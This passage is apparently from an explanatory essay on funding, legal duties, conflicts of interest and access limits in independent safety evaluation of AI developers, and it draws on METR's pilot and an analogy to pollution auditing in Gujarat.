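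Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as an evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both central payment and a ban on such ties, although polluting plants and AI companies differ in many ways.

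### What a legal duty would change

The companies' promises are voluntary. In September, six of them signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that evaluators still have no uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess.

A law can remove the option of refusing an audit. The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to do this for outside review of AI developers. A developer under such a duty can't quietly leave an audit without breaking the law, whereas METR's pilot left that option open. But a duty to be audited does not by itself stop the developer from choosing the auditor or the evidence. Gujarat's plants already had such a duty when they were hiring auditors who reported readings just under the limit. To remove those choices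 too, a law would have to let someone other than the developer appoint the auditor, and give the auditor the right to demand records that the developer had not offered.

### Security, expense and refusal

Wider access creates risks. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could leak the method by accident, or carry it to a rival that is also a client. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture, though it says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when an assessment really requires them. It also keeps METR's six researchers separate from their colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Details of biological tests could help someone build a weapon. For such cases, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer show the full details to an independent party, which can confirm publicly that the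 tests followed good practice. Readers would have to trust that party, so it matters who appointed it.

Secret test tasks have a similar drawback, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes or bias. They are also expensive to renew. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds every year. An evaluator working at this pace could not replace its tasks quickly enough to prevent developers from predicting them.

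Other safeguards cost very little. A company needs no new staff to publish the number of runs it tried, name its evidence before a test, or let an evaluator pick which records to open. The inspector's random draw costs no more than the authority's list, except for some extra driving. Companies may resist these measures mainly because of what the results could show.

Stricter terms may also lead companies to decline. If METR had insisted on publishing the list of participants at the start and letting none withdraw, one of the four companies might have refused, and the public would have learned nothing about its internal agents. METR's compromise was defensible for a first pilot because it obtained private information that no outsider could have sampled without consent. The case for such a compromise is weaker once companies have publicly promised independent assessment, because a company that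 then refuses reasonable terms has to explain why.
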